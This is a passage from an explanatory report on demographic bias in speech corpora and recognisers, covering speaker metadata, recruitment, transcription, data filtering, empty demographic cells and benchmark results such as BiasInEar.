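Speakers should choose their own ethnic labels, and the categories should normally match those of the national census so that the dataset can be compared with the population. The categories won't transfer between countries. "Asian" usually suggests South Asian in Britain and often East Asian in the United States, and neither country's list would make much sense in Nigeria. Common Voice doesn't collect speakers' ethnicity.

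Low transcription error rates don't rule out every kind of bias. Sheppard and colleagues cite research in which speech models' internal representations linked European American voices with more positive feelings than African American ones. This bias affected software that guesses emotions from speech, so a call centre's software could transcribe a customer's words perfectly and still wrongly label her as angry.

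### Education and income

School teaches the standard written language, and people with more schooling tend to use more standard grammar and rarer words, at least in formal situations. Income affects speech less directly, through where people live, what work they do and whom they talk to. In the 1960s, the linguist William Labov asked staff in three New York department stores for directions to something on the fourth floor. The staff in the most expensive store were the most likely to pronounce the r in "fourth floor".

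Both attributes also affect who records. Reading prompts aloud is difficult for adults with little schooling and impossible for those who can't read, so a corpus of read speech may contain no one who left school at ten. Online collection also requires a device and an internet connection. These obstacles exclude the same people, so a corpus can be balanced by age, gender and region and still consist mostly of graduates.

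Education is easier to record than income. Most adults can give the highest level they completed, and an international classification makes the levels comparable across countries. Income is harder to compare because the same household income supports one person better than a family of six, and a student from a rich family may have no income. A collector could ask for household income in bands and the number of people it supports, then compare the results with the national distribution. For children and students, parents' education is probably a better guide to their background.

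Few corpora record their speakers' education or income. Common Voice has no field for either, and EdAcc records education but has few speakers. Meta's dataset of voice commands, usually called Fair-Speech, is an exception. According to Meta's *Speech Fairness Dataset* (2023), it has 27,055 recordings, about 56 hours in total, from 595 people in the United States. The speakers reported their own household income, education, age, gender, ethnicity and first language. Meta paid them to make up commands for a digital assistant in response to prompts, such as one about how they would search for a song.

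The speakers therefore chose their own words, which is an advantage over read prompts. But the recordings last about seven seconds on average and cover only seven kinds of task, including playing music and making calls. Commands like "play some jazz" are too short to reveal many differences in vocabulary and grammar. A recogniser that works equally well for all income groups on these commands might still do worse for some of them in a doctor's office.

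The transcription rules may also hide part of a gap. Annotators, who worked outside the United States, transcribed only clear and unambiguous speech and flagged the rest. If poorer speakers had noisier recordings, as Herron and colleagues suggest, more of their hardest recordings would have been left out, and the measured error rate for low-income speakers would be too low. To check, Meta could publish the share of recordings that annotators rejected in each income group.

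Fair-Speech is also small. Five income groups of equal size would have 119 people each, enough for a rough comparison but not for much more detail. The dataset is available only for testing, so developers can use it to find an income gap but not to train models to reduce one.

Even a reliable income gap needs some interpretation. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for native speakers and 15% for second-language speakers, whatever their income. If 40% of the low-income group and 10% of the high-income group are second-language speakers, the two error rates are

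$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 15\% = 9\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 6\%.$$

In this example, low-income speakers get 50% more errors, although income itself has no effect. The gap is still a problem for the people affected by it, but the remedy would be more second-language speech, not simply more speech from poor people. Fair-Speech at least records first language, so a researcher can check whether it explains a gap between income groups.

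Newer projects haven't done much to fill the gap. DrivenData breaks down its 2026 results by age, race, sex, speech disorder, and the setting and source of the recordings, but not by family income. That is a pity for a project about early education, since schools in poor areas may have the fewest speech therapists and the most to gain from automated screening.

### Asking speakers or guessing from their voices

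When speakers haven't given their details, someone can listen and guess. People checked each call for gender, dialect and accent in an older collection of Mandarin phone calls from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of speech corpora, according to its *LDC September 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Software can make similar guesses much more cheaply. Acoustical Society of America's *Can You Hear Me Now?* explains that speech recognisers pick up much of this information anyway, and describes an attempt to stop Whisper from using it. The researchers trained a second program to guess traits such as age and gender from Whisper's internal features, while training Whisper to make those guesses fail.

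Guessing from a voice is a poor way to label individual speakers. A woman with a deep voice may be labelled as a man, and she may also be one of the speakers the recogniser transcribes least accurately. Counting her as a man would then make the error rate for women look lower than it is. Ethnicity, income and education are even harder to hear, and a listener who guesses them is likely to rely on stereotypes about accents.

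Even an accurate classifier can also overcount a small group. Suppose 100 of a corpus's 10,000 speakers are over 80, and software correctly labels 95% of them but also labels 5% of everyone else as over 80. It finds 95 of the older speakers and adds 495 younger ones. The corpus then seems to have 590 speakers over 80, and 84% of those labels are wrong.

Guesses are more useful for estimating a total. If a classifier labels a share $r$ of speakers as belonging to a group, and its rates of correct and false labels are $s$ and $f$, the true share is

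$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.059 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.01.$$

This recovers the correct figure of 1% in the example, even though the labels for individual speakers remain unreliable. Common Voice could use the method to estimate how many of its unlabelled English clips are spoken by women. The method works only if the classifier has the same error rates on the unlabelled speakers as on the labelled ones used to test it, which is doubtful if the two groups have different accents or microphones.

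Self-reporting is therefore the better default, especially for attributes that are partly a matter of identity. But people may round down their age or give an answer that feels safer than the true one, and the available options limit what they can say.

### What the audit of queer inclusion found

The limits of self-reporting are clearest for small groups that face discrimination. Sheppard and colleagues examined six English datasets that researchers use, or might use, to compare error rates between groups. They looked for transgender and non-binary speakers, and any others who weren't cisgender (non-transgender) men or women. The audit doesn't cover sexual orientation, which these datasets don't record.

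| Dataset | Speakers | Gender options in the dataset | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | Five categories | 1.44% |
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Four categories | 0 |
| EdAcc | 122 | Speaker's own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | Male or female | 0 |
| Fair-Speech | 593 | Male or female | 0 |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male or female | 0 |

The 0.82% in EdAcc is one person. Only Casual Conversations v2, a Meta dataset, has enough queer speakers (about 80) for even a rough comparison. Fair-Speech recorded some non-binary people, but its creators didn't want to "show skewed results" from so few speakers, so they removed the recordings. It is reasonable not to publish an error rate for a handful of people, but removing their recordings means nobody can later combine them with recordings from another dataset.

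The audit also looked at two small collections made with queer speakers, one of 14 people and one of 20. Sheppard and colleagues compared these with the other six and identified four tensions between the usual ways of collecting speech and what queer speakers may want.

One tradeoff is between scale and inclusion. Common Voice is open to anyone with a microphone and had 17 times as many speakers as Casual Conversations v2, but none who were openly transgender or non-binary. That zero may be an undercount, because most Common Voice speakers don't state a gender and a transgender woman may choose "female". Version 25.0 has 28 people in the two categories. It would have about 310 if their share of the speakers who stated a gender were the same as in Casual Conversations v2. So either few transgender and non-binary people contribute or most of them don't say so, and either way, recruiting another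 100,000 volunteers in the same way probably wouldn't help much.

Efficiency can also conflict with engagement, because crowdsourcing is fast and building trust with a community takes time. Queer researchers recruited the speakers for the two small collections through social media and, for one collection, also by word of mouth. Both collections reported an ethics review, as did EdAcc, but the other five datasets did not. The slower approach reached people the large datasets missed, but the collections have only 14 and 20 speakers, too few to test a recogniser thoroughly.

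Open access can take away speakers' control over how their voices are used. A public set of labelled queer voices could help someone build software meant to detect gay or transgender people. Researchers who want the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus, the collection of 14, must therefore meet its creator and explain their plans before they get the recordings. The other collection, A Palette of Transmasculine Voices, is freely available, but only for clinical uses such as voice coaching. This shows that open access is sometimes acceptable to the people recorded, and that the purpose matters too.

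The last tension is that fixed categories don't fit identities that are fluid or overlap. Common Voice makes speakers choose one of "male", "female", "transgender" and "non-binary", which implies that a transgender man isn't a man. Letting people choose several options and add their own words would be a simple improvement. Sheppard and colleagues question whether speech datasets need strict gender categories at all. But nobody could have done their audit without any categories, so optional labels that speakers control seem better than none.

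### Detailed metadata and the risk of identification

For other speakers too, more detailed metadata makes a corpus easier to check but also makes people easier to identify, and a voice is itself recognisable. The English part of Common Voice has nine speakers in its category for the Falkland Islands and Saint Helena, which have only a few thousand inhabitants each. Someone from the islands who knew a speaker's age band and gender might need only a few seconds of audio to name them. For Mbum, a language of Cameroon, Common Voice has ten hours of speech from seven people. Common Voice's licence forbids users to identify speakers, but people who know a speaker could still recognise the voice.

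Replacing names with random codes doesn't solve this, because the recording still contains the speaker's voice, which carries information such as their age. Lin and colleagues explain that accent, identity and emotion are mixed into the same signal as the words, so removing them tends to damage the speech.

The law may also affect who appears in a dataset. Fair-Speech has no speakers from Illinois, Texas or Washington. Meta gives no reason, but these were the three states with laws specifically about biometric data such as voiceprints. If that is the reason, laws meant to protect people's voices also excluded the three states' 50 million residents from a fairness test.

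Collectors can reduce the risk without giving up the metadata. They can publish totals for each group and keep individual profiles private, or share the profiles only with researchers who sign an agreement. They can also put broad age bands in the public version and keep exact ages in the private one. Questions on sensitive topics, such as health, should be optional, and speakers should know who will see their answers before they give them.

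DrivenData itself trained the final models on its most sensitive recordings of children, then released the models without the audio. SciPy's *Horton hears a word* (2026), the summary of a conference talk about the project, attributes the poor state of children's speech recognition to the difficulty of collecting and sharing such recordings. Keeping the audio private allowed DrivenData to use those recordings to improve the models, but outsiders have to trust its description of who the children were.

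## Recruiting, recording and transcribing without losing speakers

A collector can choose the right population and set sensible quotas but still end up with the wrong speakers. Some people never hear about the project, some can't do the task, and some record clips that a quality check rejects. How many people the collector loses, and which ones, depends a lot on how the speech is obtained.

### Whom each method leaves out

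| Method | Main attraction | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers | Cheap and open to anyone with a connection | People without internet access, spare time or confidence in reading |
| Paid crowdwork | Fast, and open to people who can't work for free | People without a suitable device or who find the software confusing |
| Fieldwork with local organisations | Reaches people who are offline | People outside the chosen areas or the partners' networks |
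| Web crawling | Huge amounts of varied speech | People who don't appear in online recordings |
| Parliamentary and religious recordings | Long recordings, often with a matching text | Almost everyone except politicians and practised readers |
| Synthetic speech | Unlimited amounts, with exact transcripts | Anyone whose way of speaking the software can't imitate |

According to Common Voice's *Community Playbook*, voice datasets over-represent white, English-speaking men, and the project wants to change this by inviting everyone to record. An open invitation hasn't been enough in English, where most clips with a gender label still come from men.

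CLEAR Global, an organisation that works on communication in marginalised languages, began its collection with Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic. It looked for speakers among linguists who already volunteered as translators. *6.1 Identifying contributor profiles* also lists basic digital literacy as a requirement. Recruiting translators is a quick way to start, but they read and write unusually well.

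The recordings were intended partly for Hajiya, a chatbot for people affected by crises in northeast Nigeria. CLEAR Global's *3.1 Designing your project* explains that community members had found the text-only chatbot difficult for people with poor reading skills. Those people have the most to gain from speech recognition, but they would struggle to record written prompts. A coordinator can include them by reading the prompts aloud or asking open questions.

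Suitable prompts can be scarce even when speakers read well. CLEAR Global found only about 1,500 usable sentences in Shuwa Arabic, so linguists wrote or adapted more, and up to three people recorded each sentence. CLEAR Global's *4.4 Reviewing the sentences* advises checking that each sentence is in the right dialect, but keeping everyday borrowings such as "mobile" in Hindi. Removing these makes the corpus less like the way people talk.

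Paying speakers allows people who can't afford to volunteer to record. But Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing still depends on internet access, which is uneven, and on people being comfortable with the software.

Religious recordings cover many languages. CMU Wilderness, a corpus of Bible readings, has nearly 700, but *Omnilingual ASR* notes that it lacks variety in subject matter, reading style and speakers. For new recordings, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues advise against asking some communities to read the Bible or novels with colonialist themes, because of those communities' religious and cultural history. People who object to the text may refuse to take part.

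### The case for crawling the web

Fieldwork takes a lot of people. *INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes an Indian collection that had 7,348 hours of speech and had involved 1,893 staff. A small team can download far more speech from the web. A large crawl is also more likely to include a wide range of accents, dialects and speaking styles, which Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang give as the main argument for crawling.

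They are not persuaded by the case for crawling speech from the web, partly because reliable transcripts are hard to get. Online captions are of unknown quality, a recogniser will repeat its existing biases, and human annotators may not know the dialect. Crawled speech also remains unbalanced. Since nobody noted who was speaking, a developer whose product fails for older women can't check how many older women were in the training data. Crawling may also violate people's privacy even where it is legal, and expose them to risks that nobody has told them about.

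The objection about transcripts doesn't apply to pre-training on audio alone. Meta pre-trained its multilingual recogniser on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, more than any fieldwork project could record. But the speakers in such audio are still unknown, and for about 460,000 of those hours the team hadn't even identified the language. It seems reasonable to use crawled audio for pre-training, if the privacy problems can be solved, and to build test sets from people who have agreed to take part and described themselves.

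### Synthetic speech

Text-to-speech software can read any text aloud, and the text then serves as an exact transcript. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues mention synthetic data as a possible way to expand datasets for low-resource languages, but question how diverse and authentic the speech would be.

Text-to-speech software needs recordings to imitate, and collectors usually make those recordings as uniform as possible. CLEAR Global's *5.5 TTS versus ASR-oriented recording* recommends a consistent tone, standard pronunciation and a normal speed for text-to-speech, but as much natural variety as possible for speech recognition. For text-to-speech in Hausa and Kanuri, the organisation planned 10 to 20 hours of single-speaker recordings, with voice artists chosen to sound like a respected middle-aged woman. A single voice suits a chatbot, but a recogniser trained on the output would get thousands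 of sentences in much the same voice. Shuwa Arabic, which had the fewest written sentences, wasn't part of the text-to-speech plan.

Voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's voice from a recording, can supply more voices, but adding them soon stops helping. In the experiment on children's speech described earlier, there was no further benefit beyond 40 voices.

Cloning also leaves the wording unchanged. A synthetic African American voice will say "he a pastor" only if that sentence is in the text. Synthetic speech could help add such constructions to training data, provided that speakers of the dialect write the sentences. It is a poor choice for a test set, because a recogniser that does well on the software's version of an accent might still do badly on people who have it.

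### How IndicVoices found its speakers

The Indian collection, IndicVoices, had recorded 16,237 people in 145 districts and 22 languages by 2024. About 74% of the speech consists of people answering questions in their own words, 17% is conversation and 9% is read. The work in each district went roughly like this:

1. The team chose districts where the language is the main one, aiming to cover 60–80% of them. It set minimum quotas for age, education and occupation, including at least 15% of speakers with no schooling.
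2. It looked for local partners. Commercial agencies worked well for ten languages, including Hindi and Tamil, but often had no contacts in the remote areas where people speak Dogri, Manipuri or Santali. For the other 12 languages, the team turned to language foundations, universities and independent social-sector workers.
3. One or two well-connected local people spread the word. Five to seven coordinators ran the sessions, and about half of them were women, so that female participants would feel comfortable. People could come to a central place or, in some districts, record at home.
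4. Each participant recorded on their own phone, with an app that also works offline. Participants who couldn't read got no reading tasks. Pairs of strangers also acted out scenes over an ordinary phone line, such as a customer haggling over vegetables.
5. After one to four hours, each participant had recorded at least 20 minutes of speech and received half a day's wages at the local rate.

Journalists helped write the first set of questions, but some were too technical, and a pilot in a rural district led to further changes. In Madurai, nearly everyone who described a tourist attraction chose the same temple, so the team added hints to prompt other answers. Without these changes, the corpus could have had a much narrower vocabulary, even with thousands of speakers.

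Checkers noticed voices that didn't match the stated age or gender, and found that some of this information had been deliberately falsified to meet the diversity quotas. In other cases, several people had recorded under one name, or one person had posed as several. The team then asked each participant for a short video, which only women on the quality team watched, and deleted it after checking. Women who didn't want to appear on video could have a live call with a female checker instead. A collection that pays people to fill quotas probably needs a check like this, since false metadata would undermine any later demographic comparisons.

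Javed and colleagues would have liked to record four to five times the 100 to 150 speakers per district they aimed for. But a project has to pay speakers for half a day even if they record for only five minutes, so using shorter sessions to include more people would have raised the budget four- or fivefold. Warm-up questions would also have taken up the first few minutes of each session. These constraints limit how far a project can follow the earlier advice to spend the next hour of recording on new people.

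IndicVoices still leaves out some speakers. It has no one under 18, and for Hindi and Urdu the team expected to skip about 40% of the districts to save money. It records each language only where most people speak it, which excludes a Tamil speaker in Delhi, for example. A recogniser trained only on IndicVoices had a word error rate (WER) of 15.0% on its Hindi test recordings, compared with 20.5% for the best of four existing systems. That is encouraging, but the recogniser had an advantage because its training and test recordings came from the same project.

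### How Meta commissioned speech in 348 languages

For its own corpus, Meta planned to record ten native speakers for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, often in remote areas.

Speakers could choose from more than 1,500 questions, such as whether it's better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. That was far more than anyone needed for an hour, so people could skip questions they found dull or uncomfortable. They could also wander off the subject, as did one speaker who began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing how the local birds nest.

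The team couldn't always find ten speakers. In some languages, the available speakers each recorded more than an hour to make up the total, so a language with ten hours of speech may have fewer than ten speakers.

Quality control began with a partial delivery. Software screened it for damaged files, unexpected lengths and excessive noise, and linguists inspected a few files per language. The team sent the results to the contractors early enough for them to fix the causes. Once all the files had arrived, trained technicians examined the recordings and transcripts, with in-depth checks for 279 languages. Contractors redid faulty work where possible, and the team excluded what could not be redone.

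These were the most common critical problems:

| Recordings | Share | Transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause or silence | 27.3% | Doesn't match the recording | 51.2% |
| Speech cut off | 15.6% | Incomplete or summarised | 22.0% |
| Other human voices | 10.6% | Wrong writing system | 10.5% |
| Background noise | 9.4% | Wrong tags | 8.2% |
| Unnatural speech | 9.1% | Numbers written as digits | 2.0% |
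| Low volume | 5.3% | Inconsistent tags | 1.4% |

*Omnilingual ASR* labels these figures as percentages of files, but they are probably shares of the critical errors. If they were percentages of files, half of all transcripts wouldn't match their recordings, which is hard to believe. The transcript figures also add up to 95%. If they are shares of errors, they show which problems were common but not how many files failed.

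Most mismatches came from pairing a recording with the wrong file, which is easy to fix if someone notices early. A summarised transcript is harder to fix because someone has to listen to the whole recording again.

### Transcribers who don't know the dialect

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite research that traced more than 15% of recognition errors to mistakes in the human transcripts. These mistakes often happen because annotators don't speak the dialect well, and other studies have found systematic errors in transcripts of African American English.

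Suppose a speaker says "he a pastor" and the annotator writes "he's a pastor". If the recording is in the training data, the recogniser learns to add a verb the speaker didn't say. If it is in the test data, a recogniser that correctly outputs "he a pastor" is marked wrong on one word in three, a word error rate (WER) of 33%, while one that rewrites the sentence in standard English gets a perfect score.

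Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang recommend choosing annotators whose demographics match the speakers', and reporting the annotators' demographics when this isn't possible. For a dialect, it would be better to test whether annotators know it, since people of the same age and ethnicity as the speakers may not know it. Having them transcribe a few recordings that an expert has already transcribed would be enough.

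People who speak a dialect can't always write it. Meta's team found that some native speakers were less comfortable with the written language, and that others had no device that supported the script. On-site typists transcribed some recordings. In other cases, one person wrote the transcript by hand and another typed it up elsewhere. Each extra person made mistakes more likely.

Inconsistent transcripts in a language without settled spelling can limit a recogniser even when every annotator knows the language perfectly. If half the annotators spell a word one way and half another, and nothing in the audio indicates which, the recogniser can do no better than give each option a probability of 0.5 at the letter where the spellings diverge. Its average penalty there is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and more data with the same mixture won't reduce it.

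Javed and colleagues dealt with the difference between spoken and standard forms by transcribing everything twice. The first transcript records what the speaker said, and the second converts it to textbook spelling. Many Hindi speakers pronounce *mujhe* ("to me") as *muje*, so the first transcript has *muje* and the second *mujhe*. About 700 transcribers worked on the project, with two rounds of review. In-house experts produced the second transcript.

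Both levels of transcription are worth keeping. The second gives a recogniser consistent spelling, but it can also remove dialect forms. In one example, it changes *humae gaon* ("our village") to the standard *humare gaon*. It also requires a standard to convert to. Where there isn't one, linguists and speakers can agree on a spelling guide before transcription starts, or the collector can accept several spellings when scoring a test.

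### How cleaning removes people

Before releasing a corpus, engineers usually discard poor recordings and doubtful transcripts. This can change who is in the corpus, even if the filter doesn't use any information about the speakers.

Suppose a group supplies 10% of the clips, and a filter discards 20% of its clips but only 2% of everyone else's. The group's new share is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.080}{0.962} \approx 8.3\%.$$

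The filter removes only 3.8% of the corpus, which looks harmless, but more than half of the discarded clips come from a tenth of the data. Corpora often go through several filters. If each one discards the same proportions of what remains, the losses build up:

| Filters applied | Clips remaining | Group's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| One | 96.2% | 8.3% |
| Two | 92.8% | 6.9% |
| Three | 89.8% | 5.7% |

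Noise filters can exclude some groups of speakers more than others. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite research that found higher noise levels in areas where more residents are poor, unemployed or less educated. Noise levels were also higher in areas with more households in which nobody over 14 speaks English very well, so a noise filter could remove second-language accents along with low-income speakers.

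Meta's checkers treated a crowing rooster, a car horn or a second voice in the background as a critical error. People in villages and crowded homes can't do much about these sounds. Javed and colleagues, who wanted recordings from farms and open spaces, accepted a flawed recording if a person could still transcribe it.

Rules about delivery can exclude people with speech impairments. CLEAR Global's *5.2 Guidelines for validation* asks for no slurring or mumbling, and its *5.1 Guidelines for recording* tells speakers to re-record if they hesitate. Meta counted consistent stuttering and mid-speech pauses of more than five seconds as critical errors. Someone with dysarthria or a stutter could follow all the instructions and still have every clip rejected. These rules also conflict with CLEAR Global's advice to make recordings for speech recognition as natural and varied as possible.

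The choice of validators can also exclude speakers. In CLEAR Global's system, contributors could judge other people's recordings once they had recorded for an hour and had an approval rate of at least 80%. If the first validators mistake an unfamiliar accent for unclear speech, speakers with that accent may never qualify to correct them. CLEAR Global gives more weight to the ratings of trusted linguists, which would help if those linguists include a speaker of each main dialect.

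Another common filter runs an existing recogniser over each clip and discards the clip if the output differs too much from the human transcript. This is meant to catch bad transcripts, but it can also discard good ones when the recogniser is wrong. Applied to Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, a 50% WER limit would have discarded 23% of the Black speakers' snippets but only 1.6% of the white speakers', although the transcripts were fine. The Black speakers' share of the snippets would have fallen from half to about 44%.

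Meta's team used this method much more cautiously, setting the limit at a WER of 150% to 250%, depending on the source, after examining what each setting would remove. A WER above 150% is possible only if the recogniser's output has more than one and a half times as many words as the transcript, which usually means that the transcript is incomplete or belongs to another recording. In the team's published examples, listening confirmed that the output was closer to the audio than the transcript was.

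Even a lenient limit on word error rate (WER) can discard correct transcripts of very short clips. The filter would have discarded the correct transcript of the child saying "firetruck", which had a WER of 500%. Unsettled word boundaries can also raise the WER, since the recogniser may write as three words what the annotator wrote as one. Character error rate would be a safer measure in that case.

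A collector can find most of these problems by counting the rejected clips in each group before deleting any. If a filter removes 2% of clips overall but 20% from one district, someone who speaks the local variety should listen to a sample of the rejected clips. Clips that a person can transcribe should normally go back into the corpus, tagged for noise or disfluency so that users who need clean audio can exclude them.

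## Checking the combinations of language, variety and speaker

A corpus can have enough women and enough speakers with a regional accent but no men with that accent. Suppose it has 100 speakers, half of them men and half women. Half have a standard accent and half a regional one, and every regional speaker is a woman:

| | Standard accent | Regional accent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 50 | 50 |
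| Men | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both totals look balanced, yet two of the four cells are empty. The totals can't rule this out. If $W$ of $N$ speakers are women and $R$ have a regional accent, the number of regional women, $x$, can be anything in the range

$$\max(0,\; W + R - N) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \min(W, R),$$

which here runs from 0 to 50. In a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns, the totals leave $(r-1)(c-1)$ numbers open, so more categories mean more ways for a gap to hide.

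The empty cells also make it impossible to tell whether accent or gender explains a difference in error rates. Say a recogniser gets 16% of the women's words wrong and 10% of the men's. Accent could account for all six points, or gender could. The accent could also add ten points while being a woman subtracts four. More recordings of the same 100 people wouldn't help, but recording some men with the regional accent would. If their error rate were 15%, accent would explain five points among men. Checking whether it has the same effect among women would also require recording some women with the standard accent.

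To find such gaps, a checker can count the speakers in each cell and compare that with the count expected if the two attributes were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by $N$. In the example, the expected count is 25 for every cell, but the real counts are 0 and 50. The expected count is a reasonable target when no census has a cross-table for the reference population, but a poor one for attributes that are related in real life, such as age and a dialect that mostly older people speak.

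### Gaps in real cross-tables

Fair-Speech, Meta's dataset of voice commands, had a problem similar to the 100-speaker example. Its creators found that the word error rate (WER) was about twice as high for men as for women, but the men were far more likely to be African American. When Herron and colleagues compared only groups that matched on every recorded attribute except gender, the overall gap between men and women was no longer significant. Speakers aged 31 to 45 had also seemed harder to recognise than other adults, and that difference disappeared in the same way. The gap between Black and white speakers remained. A developer who trusted the original figures might have spent the budget on recording more men.

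Beck and colleagues published age and gender counts for each accent in their call-centre test set, so anyone can look for empty cells. These are some of the rows for age:

| Accent | 18–30 | 30–50 | 50–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Southern American | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Singaporean | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South African | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| All 14 accents | 76 | 56 | 24 |

Five of the 42 cells in the full table are empty and four have one speaker, so comparing Chinese with Southern American speakers also means comparing people under 30 with people over 30. Accent is still the more likely reason for the difference in their error rates, because voices change little between early adulthood and late middle age. Mixing accent with age in this way would be a much more serious problem in a corpus that included children.

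The published counts break accent down by age and by gender separately, but not by both together. There is only one British man, so at least two of the three age bands have no British men, and the counts don't show which ones.

Choosing a balanced subset can remove this kind of overlap if there are enough speakers. *VIBE* (2026), a test of bias in audio language models, selected 406 second-language speakers of English from the Speech Accent Archive, with six first languages and a balance of men and women. Excluding some groups of speakers also works. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) used 951 speakers from a Sonos dataset. To isolate the effect of gender, it excluded children, non-native speakers and anyone with a recorded ethnicity, so it can't show whether gender matters among children or non-native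 speakers.

### Ten speakers and eighteen cells

*Omnilingual ASR* aimed for ten speakers per language in its commissioned corpus. Two genders, three age bands and three regions make 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, so ten speakers leave at least eight combinations empty, however carefully anyone recruits. Six speakers leave at least 12 empty.

Ten speakers can still cover a lot if the collector plans the combinations in advance. This arrangement needs only nine:

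| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Woman | Man | Woman |
| Middle-aged | Man | Woman | Man |
| Older | Woman | Man | Woman |

Half the cells are empty, but every age band occurs in every region, and both genders occur in every age band and every region. No two attributes coincide completely, unlike gender and accent in the first example. The tenth speaker could be another man, to even out the numbers. One person per cell is far too few to compare error rates, but this arrangement costs no more than recruiting whoever is available, if suitable people can be found.

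Bible recordings are at the other extreme, with many languages and very few voices in each. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes MMS-lab, which has 44,700 hours of New Testament readings in 1,107 languages. That is about 40 hours per language, four times what Meta later commissioned. But the recordings almost always have a single speaker, often a man, so a typical language fills one of the 18 cells.

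A few languages have recordings in more than one dialect. Poqomchi', a Mayan language of Guatemala, has recordings in a western and an eastern dialect. If each dialect has only one reader, a difference in error rates could come from the dialect or from the reader.

### Hours and speakers

A cell can also look full because a few people talked a lot. Suppose a corpus has 20 hours from 20 speakers of a dialect, but two of them recorded seven hours each and the other 18 recorded 20 minutes each. The average is an hour per speaker, although 18 of the 20 recorded only a third of that.

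A simple measure is the share of a group's hours that comes from the 10% of speakers who recorded the most. Here it is 70% (14 of 20 hours), compared with 10% if everyone had recorded equally. The effective number used for languages also works for speakers. If $p_i$ is each speaker's share of the hours, $1/\sum p_i^2$ is 4 here, so by this measure the 20 speakers are only as diverse as four who recorded equally.

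The imbalance can also distort test results. If everyone talks at the same speed, and the recogniser gets 8% of words wrong for the two prolific speakers and 20% for each of the other 18, the error rate over all 20 hours is about 11.6%, which is much lower than the rate for most of the speakers.

Limiting each person's contribution prevents one speaker from supplying too much of the data. LibriSpeech has at most 25 minutes from any speaker, according to Berrebbi and colleagues, so nobody supplies more than about 0.4% of its 100-hour training set. For a language with few willing speakers, it's better to keep the recordings that exceed the limit and report each speaker's share.

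Extra hours also can't make up for too few speakers in a test. Herron and colleagues estimate how many each group needs:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in WER between two groups, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between speakers, and the $z$ values depend on how sure the tester wants to be. For a difference of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, they get about 35 speakers per group. That matches a two-sided test at the usual settings, but the one-sided test they describe would need about 28. Detecting a difference of five points would take four times as many speakers. Longer recordings give a more accurate error rate for each person, but only adding more people can average out the differences between them.

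At 35 speakers per cell, the 18 cells would need 630 speakers for each language.

### An experiment that varies the facets separately

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, avoided empty cells by generating the speech. Their dataset, BiasInEar, tests audio language models, which answer spoken questions, and it measures the answers instead of the transcripts. They made it as follows:

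1. They took 400 multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean from Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge.
2. A language model rewrote formulas and symbols as words that a person could read aloud.
3. Google's Gemini text-to-speech software read each question in a male and a female voice, following an instruction that named the language and accent. There were seven accents in all.
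4. They played the answer options in the original order and in reverse.

Each question therefore has 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 versions, for a total of 11,200 spoken questions and 70.8 hours. These are the scores of one of the nine models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the options in their original order:

| Language | Accent | Correct, female voice | Correct, male voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | American | 80.00% | 82.00% |
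| English | British | 81.25% | 81.00% |
| English | Indian | 80.50% | 80.00% |
| Chinese | Beijing | 66.75% | 62.75% |
| Chinese | Northeastern | 64.50% | 64.75% |
| Korean | Seoul | 63.75% | 63.00% |
| Korean | Jeolla | 63.50% | 61.50% |

Language makes the biggest difference, with English scoring 17 to 19 percentage points higher than Korean. Changing the accent within a language changes the score by at most 2.25 points, and changing the voice by at most four. The effect of the voice also depends on the accent, since the female voice did better with a Beijing accent and worse with an American one. One point is only four questions, so the small differences could be due to chance.

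Wei and colleagues also measured how much each factor changed the model's consistency. For each question, they calculated the entropy of its answers on a scale from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (evenly spread over all four). They then took the average difference in entropy between the levels of a factor, such as the two voices:

$$\text{APES} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| H_i - H_j \right|$$

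$L$ is the number of levels and $H_i$ is the entropy at level $i$. If a model always picks the same option with the male voice but splits evenly between two options with the female voice, the entropies are 0 and 0.5, so the shift is 0.5.

| Model | Language | Accent | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.182 | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.238 | 0.218 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 0.288 | 0.213 | 0.166 |
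| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.271 | 0.194 | 0.158 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 0.290 | 0.172 | 0.156 |

For all five models, the shift is largest for language, then accent, then gender. But the gap between accent and gender may be partly an artefact. These figures cover only the original option order, so there are only two answers per accent and seven per gender. Entropy is noisier when based on two answers than on seven, and this noise tends to enlarge the shift.

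The facets clearly behave differently in this test, and checking only for a gender effect would have missed the language effect. However, part of the language effect is unrelated to speech. In the same comparison, changing the language produced a shift of 0.080 when Gemini 2.5 Flash received the questions as text and 0.146 when it received them as audio.

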